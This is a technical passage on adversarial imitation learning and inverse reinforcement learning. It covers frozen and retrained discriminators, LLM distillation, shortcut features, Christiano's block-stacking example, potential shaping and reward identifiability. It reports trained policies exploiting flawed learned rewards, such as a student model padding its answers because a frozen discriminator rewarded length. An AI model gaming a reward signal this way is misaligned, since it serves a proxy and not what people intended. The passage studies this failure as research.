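Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the same collection of dialogues. Over four rounds, its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while another pass of ordinary fine-tuning instead lowered it to 57.23. The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the last, which they interpret as the model reaching its limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ to 5 for the final one, and either change would shrink the gains. They describe the target as human data, although OpenAI's models produced the dialogues.

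### What a frozen discriminator does under pressure

Two groups have directly compared frozen and retrained discriminators in language models. Both studied distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a student model on answers from a teacher, GPT-5-Chat. They then trained a discriminator to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, froze it, and used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), quite unlike the teacher's. When they instead kept retraining the discriminator, they saw no sign of this over thousands of steps.

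Wiliński and colleagues could see what had gone wrong because their discriminator was a simple formula with eight inputs: another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five measures of topic, and length. For a student already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, the frozen formula gave positive weights to length and to its square. Leaving aside interactions with the other inputs, each extra token therefore raised the score by more than the one before. The student's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532.

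By the end, the discriminator scored the student's answers above real GPT-5.1 demonstrations about 92% of the time. An AI judge preferred the student's answers to the original model's in 58.1% of the comparisons that had a winner. Fine-tuning alone had reached 79.0%, so the frozen reward had undone much of the earlier progress. When the discriminator was retrained instead of frozen, the win rate was 85.8% and answers averaged 648 tokens.

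The low penalty probably contributed. Wiliński and colleagues set β to 0.01, far into the range where the formula predicts exaggeration, though their reward was log D and their training algorithm may have rescaled it. The formula also assumes that the discriminator gives the true density ratio everywhere, but a real discriminator is less reliable on answers unlike any it trained on, and the policy can drift towards answers that the discriminator scores too high.

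Freezing the classifier did much less harm when length was not among its inputs. The frozen version then reached 83.7%, and the retrained version 84.6%. Most of the damage therefore came through length, which the student could easily change. The remaining inputs included the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, and a judge is unlikely to penalize a student for exaggerating those.

When Wiliński and colleagues started from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, length did not grow uncontrollably either, and the gap was between 67.0% and 72.1%. This fits Sun and van der Schaar's prediction. A discriminator could tell the student from the demonstrations fairly well before fine-tuning but barely better than chance afterwards, so one frozen after fine-tuning had mostly small remaining differences to reward.

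### What retraining costs

Retraining stops the policy from exploiting one difference indefinitely, because the reward for that difference disappears once the policy has overshot. But it doesn't guarantee a closer match. Even with retraining, Wiliński and colleagues' fine-tuned student ended up further from the demonstrations than it started. A measure of the distance between the student's distribution and the demonstrations' on the eight inputs rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the judge's scores for the answers improved.

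The drawback of training the discriminator alongside the student is that the reward keeps changing. If the student stops making some mistake for a while, the discriminator no longer sees examples of it and may stop penalising it. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) reports six occasions in one run of standard training when the discriminator did worse than chance at telling the answers of the teacher, GPT-5 Chat, from the student's latest ones. When this happens, the reward tends to push the student away from the teacher.

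To remedy this, they drew half of the discriminator's training examples from the student's answers over roughly the previous 16 steps. This cut the dips from six to one and raised the judges' average scores by 1 to 2 percentage points. It partly returns to freezing the discriminator, which now estimates the density ratio against a mixture of present and past students. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time, while the current student gives it 20% of the time and recent versions gave it 50%. Mixing the current and recent versions lowers that answer's advantage in log-odds over the alternative from 2.77 to 2.01, so the student is pushed in the same direction but less strongly.

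The two models also have to start out evenly matched. Ye and colleagues' student scored 50.8 on their main test when both models had a warm-up phase, but 49.0 when the discriminator had none, slightly below the 49.2 from fine-tuning alone. Training can also become unstable at the end, when the model imitates its data so well that the discriminator has little to detect. Cai and Provilkov (2025) report in *Escaping the Verifier* that their first critic, a classifier of single answers, approached random guessing at this stage and destabilised the policy. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability from retraining their discriminator, but it had only a few dozen coefficients, whereas Ye and colleagues' was as large as the student.

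## When the match is only partial

The calculations so far assumed a discriminator that outputs the true density ratio and a policy that can copy the demonstrator exactly. Real discriminators are neural networks of limited size trained on a limited number of recordings, and a robot's body may not be able to do what a person does. Training still runs under these conditions, but a policy that scores well with the discriminator may behave quite differently from the demonstrator.

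### What a limited classifier measures

With a finite set of recordings, a perfect discriminator would be useless. Suppose someone makes 1,000 recordings of a person's arm movements, so precise that no movement ever repeats exactly. A classifier with unlimited capacity could memorise them and label every other movement as machine-made. It would always be right, even about a policy that moved exactly as the person does. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove a version of this for a bell-shaped distribution in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distribution and a finite sample from it is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), the highest possible value.

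The *neural net distance* measures how well networks of ordinary size can tell two distributions apart. It is the largest difference in average score that any network in a given class can produce between them. If the networks have p parameters, about p/ε² samples from each distribution (ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor) are enough to estimate the distance to within ε. The discriminator's findings on a large enough set of recordings therefore also hold for the demonstrator's behaviour in general.

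The same result implies that a model that had memorised about p/ε² human samples and only ever repeated those would be within ε of the full human distribution. The discriminator couldn't detect the lack of variety, so a low distance doesn't prove a match. More human data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size. For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million samples. Most imitation experiments record far fewer, so the theorem doesn't predict that policies will get by with a small repertoire.

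*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) analyses how designers must choose a class of discriminators rich enough to detect real differences, but small enough that what it detects in the recordings also holds for data outside them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that a small measured distance can mean either that two distributions are close or that the class is "too weak to see the difference".

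A discriminator's accuracy can be close to chance even when a policy clearly differs from the data it imitates. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained a GAIL policy on a simulated version of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. The discriminator was right only 55% to 60% of the time, which would normally suggest a close match. Yet the policy drifted passively towards the centre of the board and played poorly. It commanded the maximum allowed speed of 1 metre per second on 99.65% of steps, while the AI policy it was imitating never exceeded 0.2 metres per second. A rule that checked only speed would have told the two apart almost every time.

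The discriminator's low accuracy suggests that it largely missed this difference, at least if it received the commands at their true scale. Sohm and colleagues think, however, that it may have relied on this difference alone. They paused its training whenever its accuracy on the policy's samples passed 75%, which may have kept it weak. It had learned that the expert stays near the ball, but varying the distance to the ball moved its output, D, only between 0.50 and 0.52, so the policy had little to gain by staying close.

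The training objective is therefore closer to "be indistinguishable from the demonstrator to this classifier, given the features it receives", which is narrower than "behave like the demonstrator". How much this matters depends on whether the classifier misses something the demonstrator cares about.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats imitation as matching *moments*, which are averages of functions of the situation and the action, such as a driver's average speed. The discriminator searches a class of these functions for the one whose average differs most between the policy and the demonstrator. The demonstrator's true reward is unknown, but it is also a function of this kind. If the class includes it, the policy's shortfall in true reward can't exceed the largest difference the discriminator could find. If no average differs by more than ε per step,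 the shortfall over T steps is at most εT, whereas the errors of plain copying can grow with T².

Under this guarantee, a policy could do as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards without anyone identifying those standards. But the true reward, which represents them, has to be in the class. If a discriminator receives the speed of the driver who always slows down at a school, but not her location, it can check how often she drives slowly but not where. A policy could then match her on every available average and still speed past the school.

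### Shortcuts

A discriminator with more inputs is less likely to miss something important, but it also has more ways to tell the two sources apart that have nothing to do with the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that this can ruin training. They trained simulated robot arms to imitate human operators from camera images, with 100 demonstrations per task. In one task the arm has to lift a red block, and its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is succeeding. A version of GAIL scored about 165. When the researchers added two more blocks that had no role in the task, the score fell to about 30.

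The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. The blocks started elsewhere in the policy's episodes, so the discriminator could label those episodes machine-made whatever the arm did, and the reward carried little information about lifting. Two checks support this explanation. D was below one half for human demonstrations that the discriminator hadn't trained on, and GAIL did much better when the policy's training episodes started from block positions copied from the demonstrations.

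The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, the arm is clumsy, so the discriminator can use features that matter to the task. Later, those features become less informative, and the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant ones.

The arm had no control over where the blocks started, but a policy that can influence an irrelevant feature may pursue that feature instead of the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels by the background of the picture. A camera operator who had to satisfy this classifier might end up pointing the camera at scenery with no animals in it.

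Żołna and colleagues' remedy, TRAIL, takes one set of images from the demonstrations and another from the policy's episodes, chosen so that the two sets differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. The first ten frames of each episode work because the arm has hardly done anything yet. Whenever the discriminator can tell the two sets apart, training pushes it to stop using the differences it relied on. TRAIL raised the score on the task with the extra blocks from about 30 to about 180.

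Both methods in this comparison also ended training episodes early, once the discriminator's scores rose, so that success stayed rare in the policy's data and the discriminator kept classifying it as human. Both randomly altered the images, for instance by cropping them or changing the brightness. Without these alterations, TRAIL scored only about 10 with the extra blocks. TRAIL also depends on knowledge that isn't in the demonstrations, because a designer has to judge that differences in the early frames are irrelevant.

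Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, tried a remedy that doesn't need this judgement, mainly to address discriminators that become too accurate. If a discriminator classifies everything the policy does as machine-made, all of it earns nearly the same low reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which changes would help. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes the same problem in motion imitation, and reports that a discriminator's predictions can also be unstable when it continues training while the policy stays fixed.

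Peng and colleagues' discriminator compresses its input into a noisy code and classifies the code. They capped the information the code could carry about the input at 0.5, below the one bit needed to separate two equally common sources without error. The codes for human and machine samples therefore always overlap, so small improvements in the policy can still change the reward.

Researchers tested the bottleneck on a simulated humanoid that had to copy a single motion-capture clip. Adding the bottleneck reduced the average joint-angle error from 0.74 to 0.36 radians for a backflip and from 1.31 to 0.40 for a dance. A hand-written reward still did better, with errors of 0.26 and 0.20. When the demonstration was a video of a run, only the policy trained with the bottleneck learned to run. The discriminator with the bottleneck responded mainly to the parts of the image around the runner, while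 the ordinary discriminator's responses showed less structure.

A bottleneck can thus steer a discriminator away from distracting detail, but the method keeps whatever best separates the two sources, whether or not it is relevant. Żołna and colleagues argue that strong regularisation makes the problem worse if an irrelevant difference is easier to learn than the relevant ones. In another of their tests, the robot's gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations than in the policy's episodes. All the information that a bottleneck lets through could be about that one difference.

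To find the distractions, Ovinnikov and Buhmann penalise the discriminator for relying on features whose connection with the human label changes from one group of demonstrations to another. On a simulated four-legged robot, this raised GAIL's average score from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the demonstrator's 4,304. In a simple navigation task, the penalty improved the score in only 16 of the 32 comparisons they list, although they report a consistent benefit.

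Shortcuts may be a greater danger when the demonstrators are people. Orsini and colleagues found that human demonstrations needed smaller discriminators, slower learning and more regularisation than demonstrations from AI policies. They suggest people's idiosyncrasies are easier to overfit to.

### A robot that cannot stack quickly

Even a perfect discriminator can give absurd results if the policy cannot do what the demonstrator does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes such a case in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. A person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds on 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. A robot takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. Christiano argues that under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates the person best by failing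 every time.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence supports him. Suppose the robot always drops the blocks, and that its drops look exactly like the person's. In an even mixture of the two sources, fast stacks make up 47.5% of attempts and drops 52.5%. The divergence is then

½ × [0.95 × log(0.95/0.475) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.525)] + ½ × log(1/0.525) ≈ 0.59.

The table compares this with other drop rates. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

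| Robot drops the blocks | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.69 | Infinite | 1.00 |
| 5% of the time | 0.66 | Infinite | 0.95 |
| 50% of the time | 0.61 | Infinite | 0.95 |
| Always | 0.59 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

A robot that never drops the blocks gets the worst score, because nothing it does resembles anything the person does. The rewards during training also favor drops. A slow stack has a D of zero, so it earns nothing under GAIL's formula. When the robot drops the blocks as often as the person, a drop has a D of one half and earns 0.69. Reinforcement learning therefore makes drops more common, which reduces their reward, but even a robot that always drops the blocks earns 0.05 for each drop. The log-odds and log D are also higher for drops than for slow stacks.

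Total variation from the person's behaviour is the same for a robot that drops the blocks 5% of the time and one that always drops them. It also determines how often the best possible classifier is right, which is 97.5% of the time for both robots. So Christiano's claim that constant failure is the hardest behaviour to distinguish from the person's holds for the logarithmic score used to train discriminators, but not for plain accuracy.

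The moment-matching view explains the tie, because total variation is the largest shortfall the robot could have under any reward between 0 and 1. If the person wants a standing pile, a robot that stacks slowly and drops the blocks 5% of the time does as well as the person, while one that always drops them falls short by 0.95. But if the person cares only about piles that stand within 3 seconds, both robots fall short by 0.95. Since total variation depends only on the largest shortfall, it is 0.95 for both robots, even when the person just wants a standing pile.

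Choosing another divergence doesn't solve the problem in general. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) considers demonstrators who steer around a tree, some to the left and some to the right, and a policy that can't reproduce both routes without sometimes hitting the tree. Suppose half the demonstrators go each way, and the policy can either always go left, or go left 25% of the time, right 25% of the time and into the tree the other 50%. The forward KL is 0.69 for the policy that sometimes crashes and infinite for the one that always goes left. The reverse KL swaps these values, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.22 for both policies. Minimizing the reverse KL therefore gives the policy that avoids the tree, but in the example with the blocks it gives a policy that always fails.

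Mismatches like these are common in robotics. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) mention self-driving cars that can't recognise hand gestures at junctions, humanoid robots whose bodies differ from ours, and machines whose parts wear out. They prove that, with enough data, an algorithm that searches for the closest available policy loses at most three times the remaining distance multiplied by the highest possible total reward. That distance, defined as twice the total variation, is at least 1.9 in the block case, so the bound is at least 5.7 times the most the robot could lose and guarantees nothing.

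That algorithm compares every pair of policies, which is impractical for neural networks. To get faster algorithms, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add a condition they call policy completeness. Roughly, the learner must be able to improve almost as much as an unrestricted learner could, under any reward in the class. The loss then doesn't grow with the square of the task's length. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* had argued that in such hard cases only repeated access to the demonstrator could prevent that growth. But the block-stacking robot doesn't meet the condition if the class includes a reward for speed, because an unrestricted learner could stack faster and this robot can't. It meets the condition if the only candidate is a reward for standing piles, so the designer again has to know something about what the person wants.

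### Falling back on maximisation

Christiano's reply is that the robot could infer what the person was trying to achieve and maximise that, or maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A rater would presumably prefer a slow stack to a collapsed one. But the person never stacks slowly, so this gives up what Christiano considers the main safety advantage of imitation, an AI that "never does anything you wouldn't do". He calls maximisation a sensible response, but still thinks it is worth trying to fix direct imitation because he would like to avoid some of maximisation's problems.

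Espinosa-Dice and colleagues want a similar result. In their example, a humanoid robot learning basketball from a person who dunks should learn a layup instead if it can't jump that high. They find that training goes better when the robot practises from situations it can reach itself than when it starts from the demonstrator's, such as in mid-air near the rim. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces a step the agent can't perform with a feasible one that leads back towards the demonstrator's path. Its agent also has an ordinary reward, so the demonstrations don't have to define the goal.

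In a later online discussion, Christiano said the essay was mostly motivated by imitating an "amplified agent", a person with AI assistants. In his scheme, a model learns to imitate this team and then becomes the assistant in a stronger team, which the next model has to imitate. A model of fixed size would eventually be unable to imitate these stronger teams. The worry is therefore less pressing for a large language model that imitates unaided people's writing, though it still applies to many robots.

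### Hiding speed from the classifier

A simpler fix is to show the discriminator only whether the pile is standing at the end. The person's record is then 95% standing and 5% collapsed, and the robot can match it exactly by stacking slowly. It would also learn to drop the blocks on 5% of attempts. The pressure to do so is weak, because a robot that never dropped them would have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.02 from the person's record.

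Orsini and colleagues encountered a real case of this in their two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering in a nail, where the policy couldn't stop when the people did. Training with these demonstrations worked better when the discriminator was given only the situations, not the actions. They suspect the policy had to make similar movements at a different speed, which the actions would reveal. In Wiliński and colleagues' experiments, leaving length out of a frozen discriminator's inputs helped in a similar way.

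The choice of camera can also hide behaviour from the discriminator, sometimes by accident. *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues, 2018) proves that matching a demonstrator's videos amounts to matching its movements, provided that every position produces a different image. With 25 demonstrations of a simulated walking robot, the paper's policy scored 5,606 from video, and GAIL scored 5,597 from exact positions and actions. With one demonstration, the video policy scored 2,506 and GAIL scored 5,674. If an object blocks the camera's view, different positions can produce the same image, so the proof doesn't apply and the discriminator can't correct what the robot does behind the object. The discriminator also compares consecutive frames, so it could detect slow stacking, which would be harder to recognise from single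 images.

Other repairs depend on similar choices. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes methods that discard or give less weight to demonstrations the learner can't reproduce. If timing counts, the robot can't reproduce any of the person's successes, so a strict filter would keep only the drops. A designer could instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If a slow stack counts as closer to a fast stack than a collapsed pile does, the best imitation is to stack slowly and drop the blocks 5% of the time. If closeness means similar duration, a pile that collapses after 2 seconds is closer to a 3-second success than a 10-second success is, so the best imitation is to fail every time.

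In each of these repairs, a designer decides which differences count, and so supplies part of the goal. The designer can't tell from the recordings alone whether speed matters, because they don't show why the person works quickly. If the person has to put a finished stack on a conveyor belt every 4 seconds, a stack that is finished late may be as useless as one that collapses.

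## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward function

Better recordings and a better classifier would solve only some of these problems. Suppose the recordings are unlimited and the policy matches the demonstrator exactly, taking each action in each situation with the same probability. Those probabilities are all the evidence the recordings can give about the demonstrator's goals, and many different reward functions produce the same probabilities.

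### Rewards that cancel out

Suppose a woman moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step she either stays where she is or goes through the door. Each step that she stays in B is worth 1 to her, and everything else is worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.9.

Now we give each room a number called its potential, 0 for A and 10 for B. At every step, we add to her reward 0.9 times the potential of the room she ends up in, minus the potential of the room she started from. Moving from A to B then adds 9 to her reward, staying in B subtracts 1, returning to A subtracts 10, and staying in A changes nothing.

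These additions cancel out along any path. If she goes from A to B and stays there forever, she gains 9 and then loses 1 at every later step, which adds up to a loss of 9 after discounting. If she goes straight back, she loses 10 one step later, which is also a loss of 9 after discounting. The additions total 0 on every path that starts in A and −10 on every path that starts in B. She can't change where she starts, so the best behaviour is the same as before.

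Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this kind of term, now known as *potential shaping*, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which studied extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning. They proved that potential shaping never changes the best policy, and that any other addition can change it in some environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.) They traced some well-known bugs to bonuses that don't have this form. For example, if the woman earned 9 for entering B but lost nothing for staying or leaving, she would do best to go back and forth. Starting from A, she would earn about 47 that way, compared with 18 for settling in B.

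The same cancellation is a problem for anyone trying to infer her reward. With the shaping term included, she earns 9 for arriving in B, earns nothing for staying there, and loses 10 for leaving. These rewards describe a different motive from enjoying her time in B, but they lead to the same behaviour.

### The identification theorem

If the woman always took the best action, her behaviour would reveal even less about her reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

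Most work on inverse reinforcement learning therefore assumes that the demonstrator is *soft-optimal*, which means that she chooses better actions exponentially more often, but not always. The probability of an action is

exp(Q − V).

Here Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. V is the value of the current situation, defined as the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all available actions. The difference Q − V, called the *soft advantage*, equals the log-probability of the action, so an action whose Q is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

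Economists use the same formula but explain it differently. In their models, a person always does what is best for her, but some of her reasons vary from moment to moment and the observer can't see them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that the two explanations predict identical data if the hidden reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. So even with unlimited recordings of someone's behaviour, you couldn't tell whether she is inconsistent because of hidden reasons or because she tends to act at random.

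The second column of the table shows how the woman behaves if she is soft-optimal. Each of the other columns gives a reward function that produces exactly this behaviour.

| Step | Probability | Staying reward | Arrival reward | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 33.5% | 0 | 0 | −1.094 |
| Go from A to B | 66.5% | 0 | 9 | −0.408 |
| Stay in B | 84.4% | 1 | 0 | −0.170 |
| Go from B to A | 15.6% | 0 | −10 | −1.856 |

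For a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, established this for economists' models of repeated choice, and Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for inverse reinforcement learning.

Kang's lecture note proves that shaping doesn't change the policy. Adding the shaping term lowers the value of every situation by its potential. The situation an action leads to is therefore worth less, but the shaping term makes up for exactly that loss. The shaping term also subtracts the current situation's potential, which lowers Q by the same amount for every action available there. The action probabilities depend only on differences in Q between these actions, so they stay the same.

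To see why nothing else leaves the policy alone, take the logarithm of the formula for the probability and rearrange it:

reward = log-probability of the action + V(current situation) − discount × V(next situation).

(If chance affects what happens next, the last term is an average.) Suppose two reward functions produce the same policy. When we subtract one from the other, the log-probabilities cancel and leave only the differences in V, which have exactly the form of a shaping term.

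The same formula shows how much freedom we have in choosing a reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that, whatever value we assign to each situation, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. In the two-room example, we have to find four rewards from only two independent probabilities, so two numbers are left free. Setting both values to zero gives the last column of the table, where the reward for an action is its log-probability. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "trivial estimator". It fits any behaviour perfectly, but we learn nothing new about the person from it.

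The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes each action in every situation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general situations and actions, and finds that rewards can also take any value on events that never happen. The driver in the earlier example never passes a school without a billboard, so even unlimited recordings can't show which of the two she slows down for.

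### The reward in a single answer

The theorem becomes much simpler for a chatbot that answers one question. The prompt is the situation and the whole answer is a single action. Nothing comes afterwards, so the value of the next situation disappears from the formula, which leaves

reward = log p_human(answer | prompt) + any function of the prompt.

The unknown function is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer is better. Provided that people are soft-optimal, their behaviour therefore fully identifies the reward for ranking answers to the same prompt. It leaves unknown only whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

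In the earlier typo example, the recovered rewards are the logarithms of the human shares: −0.36 for tidy correct answers, −2.30 for correct answers with a typo and −1.61 for wrong ones. If people were soft-optimal, this would mean they prefer a wrong answer to a correct one with a typo. It is much more likely that both are slips and that wrong answers are the more common slip. In that case, these rewards measure how likely people are to write each answer, not how much they value it.

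The wording of answers creates a similar problem. Suppose 80% of people answer a question correctly, in 100 equally common wordings, and the other 20% all make the same mistake in the same words. Each correct wording then has a probability of 0.8%, and the mistake receives a reward 3.2 higher than any correct wording does.

Even the size of these numbers depends on how random we assume people are. If an action had to be better than another by 2, rather than 1, to be 2.7 times as likely, all the recovered differences would double. Cao and colleagues assume that this degree of randomness is known.

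Even a perfect discriminator D adds nothing to this. Adding the policy's log-probability to the log-odds of D gives log p_human. Once the policy matches people exactly, developers don't need the discriminator, because the policy's own log-probability equals log p_human.

Language models write an answer one token at a time, so we can also treat each token as an action. *Beyond Imitation* does this for models fine-tuned on demonstrations. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the log-probability of each token is its reward plus a shaping term. Over a whole answer, the shaping terms cancel except for the value of the prompt, so the result is the same as before. But we can't tell how to divide the reward among the tokens. The reward for a correct calculation might come at the final number or at the step that made that number inevitable.

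*Beyond Imitation* nevertheless reports that token scores can locate mistakes. In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The researchers took a correct calculation of her pay and changed the 1.2 to 2.2. The score dropped sharply at the wrong digit, while most other scores hardly changed. Each score was the log-probability from the fine-tuned model minus that from a checkpoint halfway through its training. They subtracted the checkpoint's value because log-probabilities are never positive, so using them directly as a reward would favour short answers.

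The example shows that likelihood can be a useful guide to correctness when the demonstrations are mostly correct. It doesn't show that the model has recovered what the demonstrators valued, since a digit that rarely appears in such a place would get a low score whether or not it had. Some of the demonstrations also came from other language models.

### Fixing the reward of one action

When actions have later consequences, we need information beyond behaviour to recover a unique reward. Economists usually assume they know the reward for one action, the *anchor action*, in each situation. Kang explains that in a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action was replacing the engine, because the model already included the replacement cost.

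The two-room example illustrates the proof in Kang's lecture note. Suppose we know that the woman gets no reward for staying in A or for returning there from B.

1. Within each room, the probabilities give the differences in Q. In A, going to B is 1.985 times as likely as staying, so its Q is higher by log 1.985, or 0.69.
2. For the anchor actions we know both the reward and the log-probability, so the only unknowns left are the values of the rooms. For staying in A, we have 0 = −1.094 + V(A) − 0.9 × V(A), so V(A) is 10.94. For returning from B, we have 0 = −1.856 + V(B) − 0.9 × 10.94, so V(B) is 11.70.
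3. These values give the other rewards. Staying in B is worth −0.170 + 11.70 − 0.9 × 11.70, which is 1, and going from A to B is worth 0.

We have recovered the staying reward. With more situations, step 2 becomes a larger set of linear equations, which has exactly one solution because the discount factor is below 1.

But suppose we had wrongly guessed that staying in B is worth nothing to her and used that as the anchor for B. The same three steps would then give a V(B) of 1.70, a reward of 9 for going to B and a reward of −10 for leaving it. This is the arrival reward, and it fits her behaviour just as well.

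Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit what behaviour the model can explain. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions about new circumstances. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more to anyone who wants to use the reward in another environment. No amount of data from the original environment would be enough to detect a wrong anchor.

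There are other ways to pick out a single reward function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that fixing the average reward in each situation under some reference policy is enough. For a chatbot, we could declare that an earlier model's answers to each prompt are worth zero on average. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a least-squares rule to choose among the possible rewards. Such rules make the answer unique, but they come from the researchers rather than the demonstrator's behaviour.

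### Watching the person somewhere else

Suppose somebody locks the door from A to B, so that pushing it leaves the woman in A. If she cares about staying in B, neither pushing nor waiting now gets her there, so if she is soft-optimal she does each half the time. An agent that has learned the arrival reward still expects 9 for pushing, so it would push about 8,000 times for every time it waited. An agent that uses the log-probabilities as its reward would push two times out of three, as the woman did when the door still opened.

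This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' proof that shaping is safe in every environment, because their shaping term depends on the room the agent actually ends up in. An agent that pushed at the locked door would get nothing. The rewards in the table depend only on the room and the action, and the 9 is based on where that action used to lead.

The locked door also suggests a way to find the right reward. If we watch the woman there and see her push only half the time, we know trying the door is worth no more to her than waiting. That rules out the arrival reward and, more generally, every potential that differs between the two rooms, so we learn all four rewards up to a constant.

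Cao and colleagues prove that if two soft-optimal demonstrators have the same reward function but face sufficiently different environments, or discount the future at sufficiently different rates, their behaviour together determines the reward up to a constant. The change in environment must alter the consequences of actions in enough different ways. If the two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated probabilities can lead to large errors in the reward. The result also assumes that the demonstrators want the same things in both environments, and people's behaviour can't fully confirm that.

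### Restricting what the reward can depend on

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the situation and not on the action. The woman would then get the same immediate reward for being in B whether she chose to stay or leave, so her choice would directly reveal how much more she values being in B at the next step.

Unlike an anchor, the assumption that reward depends only on the room can conflict with the data. If it were true, she would favour B over A by the same ratio wherever she was. In the table, she is about twice as likely to choose B as A when she is in A, but 5.4 times as likely when she is in B, so the assumption cannot be true here.

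Even when such a reward does fit, it may not be unique. Imagine a worker who always alternates between day and night shifts. With a discount factor of 0.9, we could add 9 to the reward for each day shift and subtract 10 from the reward for each night shift. Each day's bonus would cancel the discounted penalty for the following night, and the worker's choices would stay the same. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition that excludes such cases. When transitions are deterministic, any two situations must be linked by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can follow from the same earlier situation. AIRL relies on a similar restriction to recover a reward.

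### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

We often don't need to know the exact reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares what a source of data leaves undetermined about the reward function with what a particular use requires. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use.

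Potential shaping is harmless when the reward is used to train a policy in the same environment. All three rewards in the table lead an ideal agent to go to B and stay there. It would do better than the woman, who leaves B 15.6% of the time. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Roads work in much the same way for the recommended trips as for the recorded ones, so it probably matters little which of the equivalent rewards the researchers found.

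A change in the environment is more dangerous, and shaping isn't the only reason. Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, worth 10 and 0. The person would behave the same way if the outcomes were worth 110 and −100, because the average is 5 in both cases. If the better outcome becomes 90% likely, the first pair of rewards gives the action an average of 9 and the second gives it 89. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, rewards that fit the old behaviour can give that action any average. This result wouldn't hold if we knew that rewards didn't depend on outcomes.

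Economists often want to predict how people will respond to a change. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under very high taxes on new cars. They then predicted that lowering this tax and raising the fuel tax would benefit most citizens. Such predictions can depend on the assumptions used to choose one reward function, although Rawat and Rust point out that some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour.

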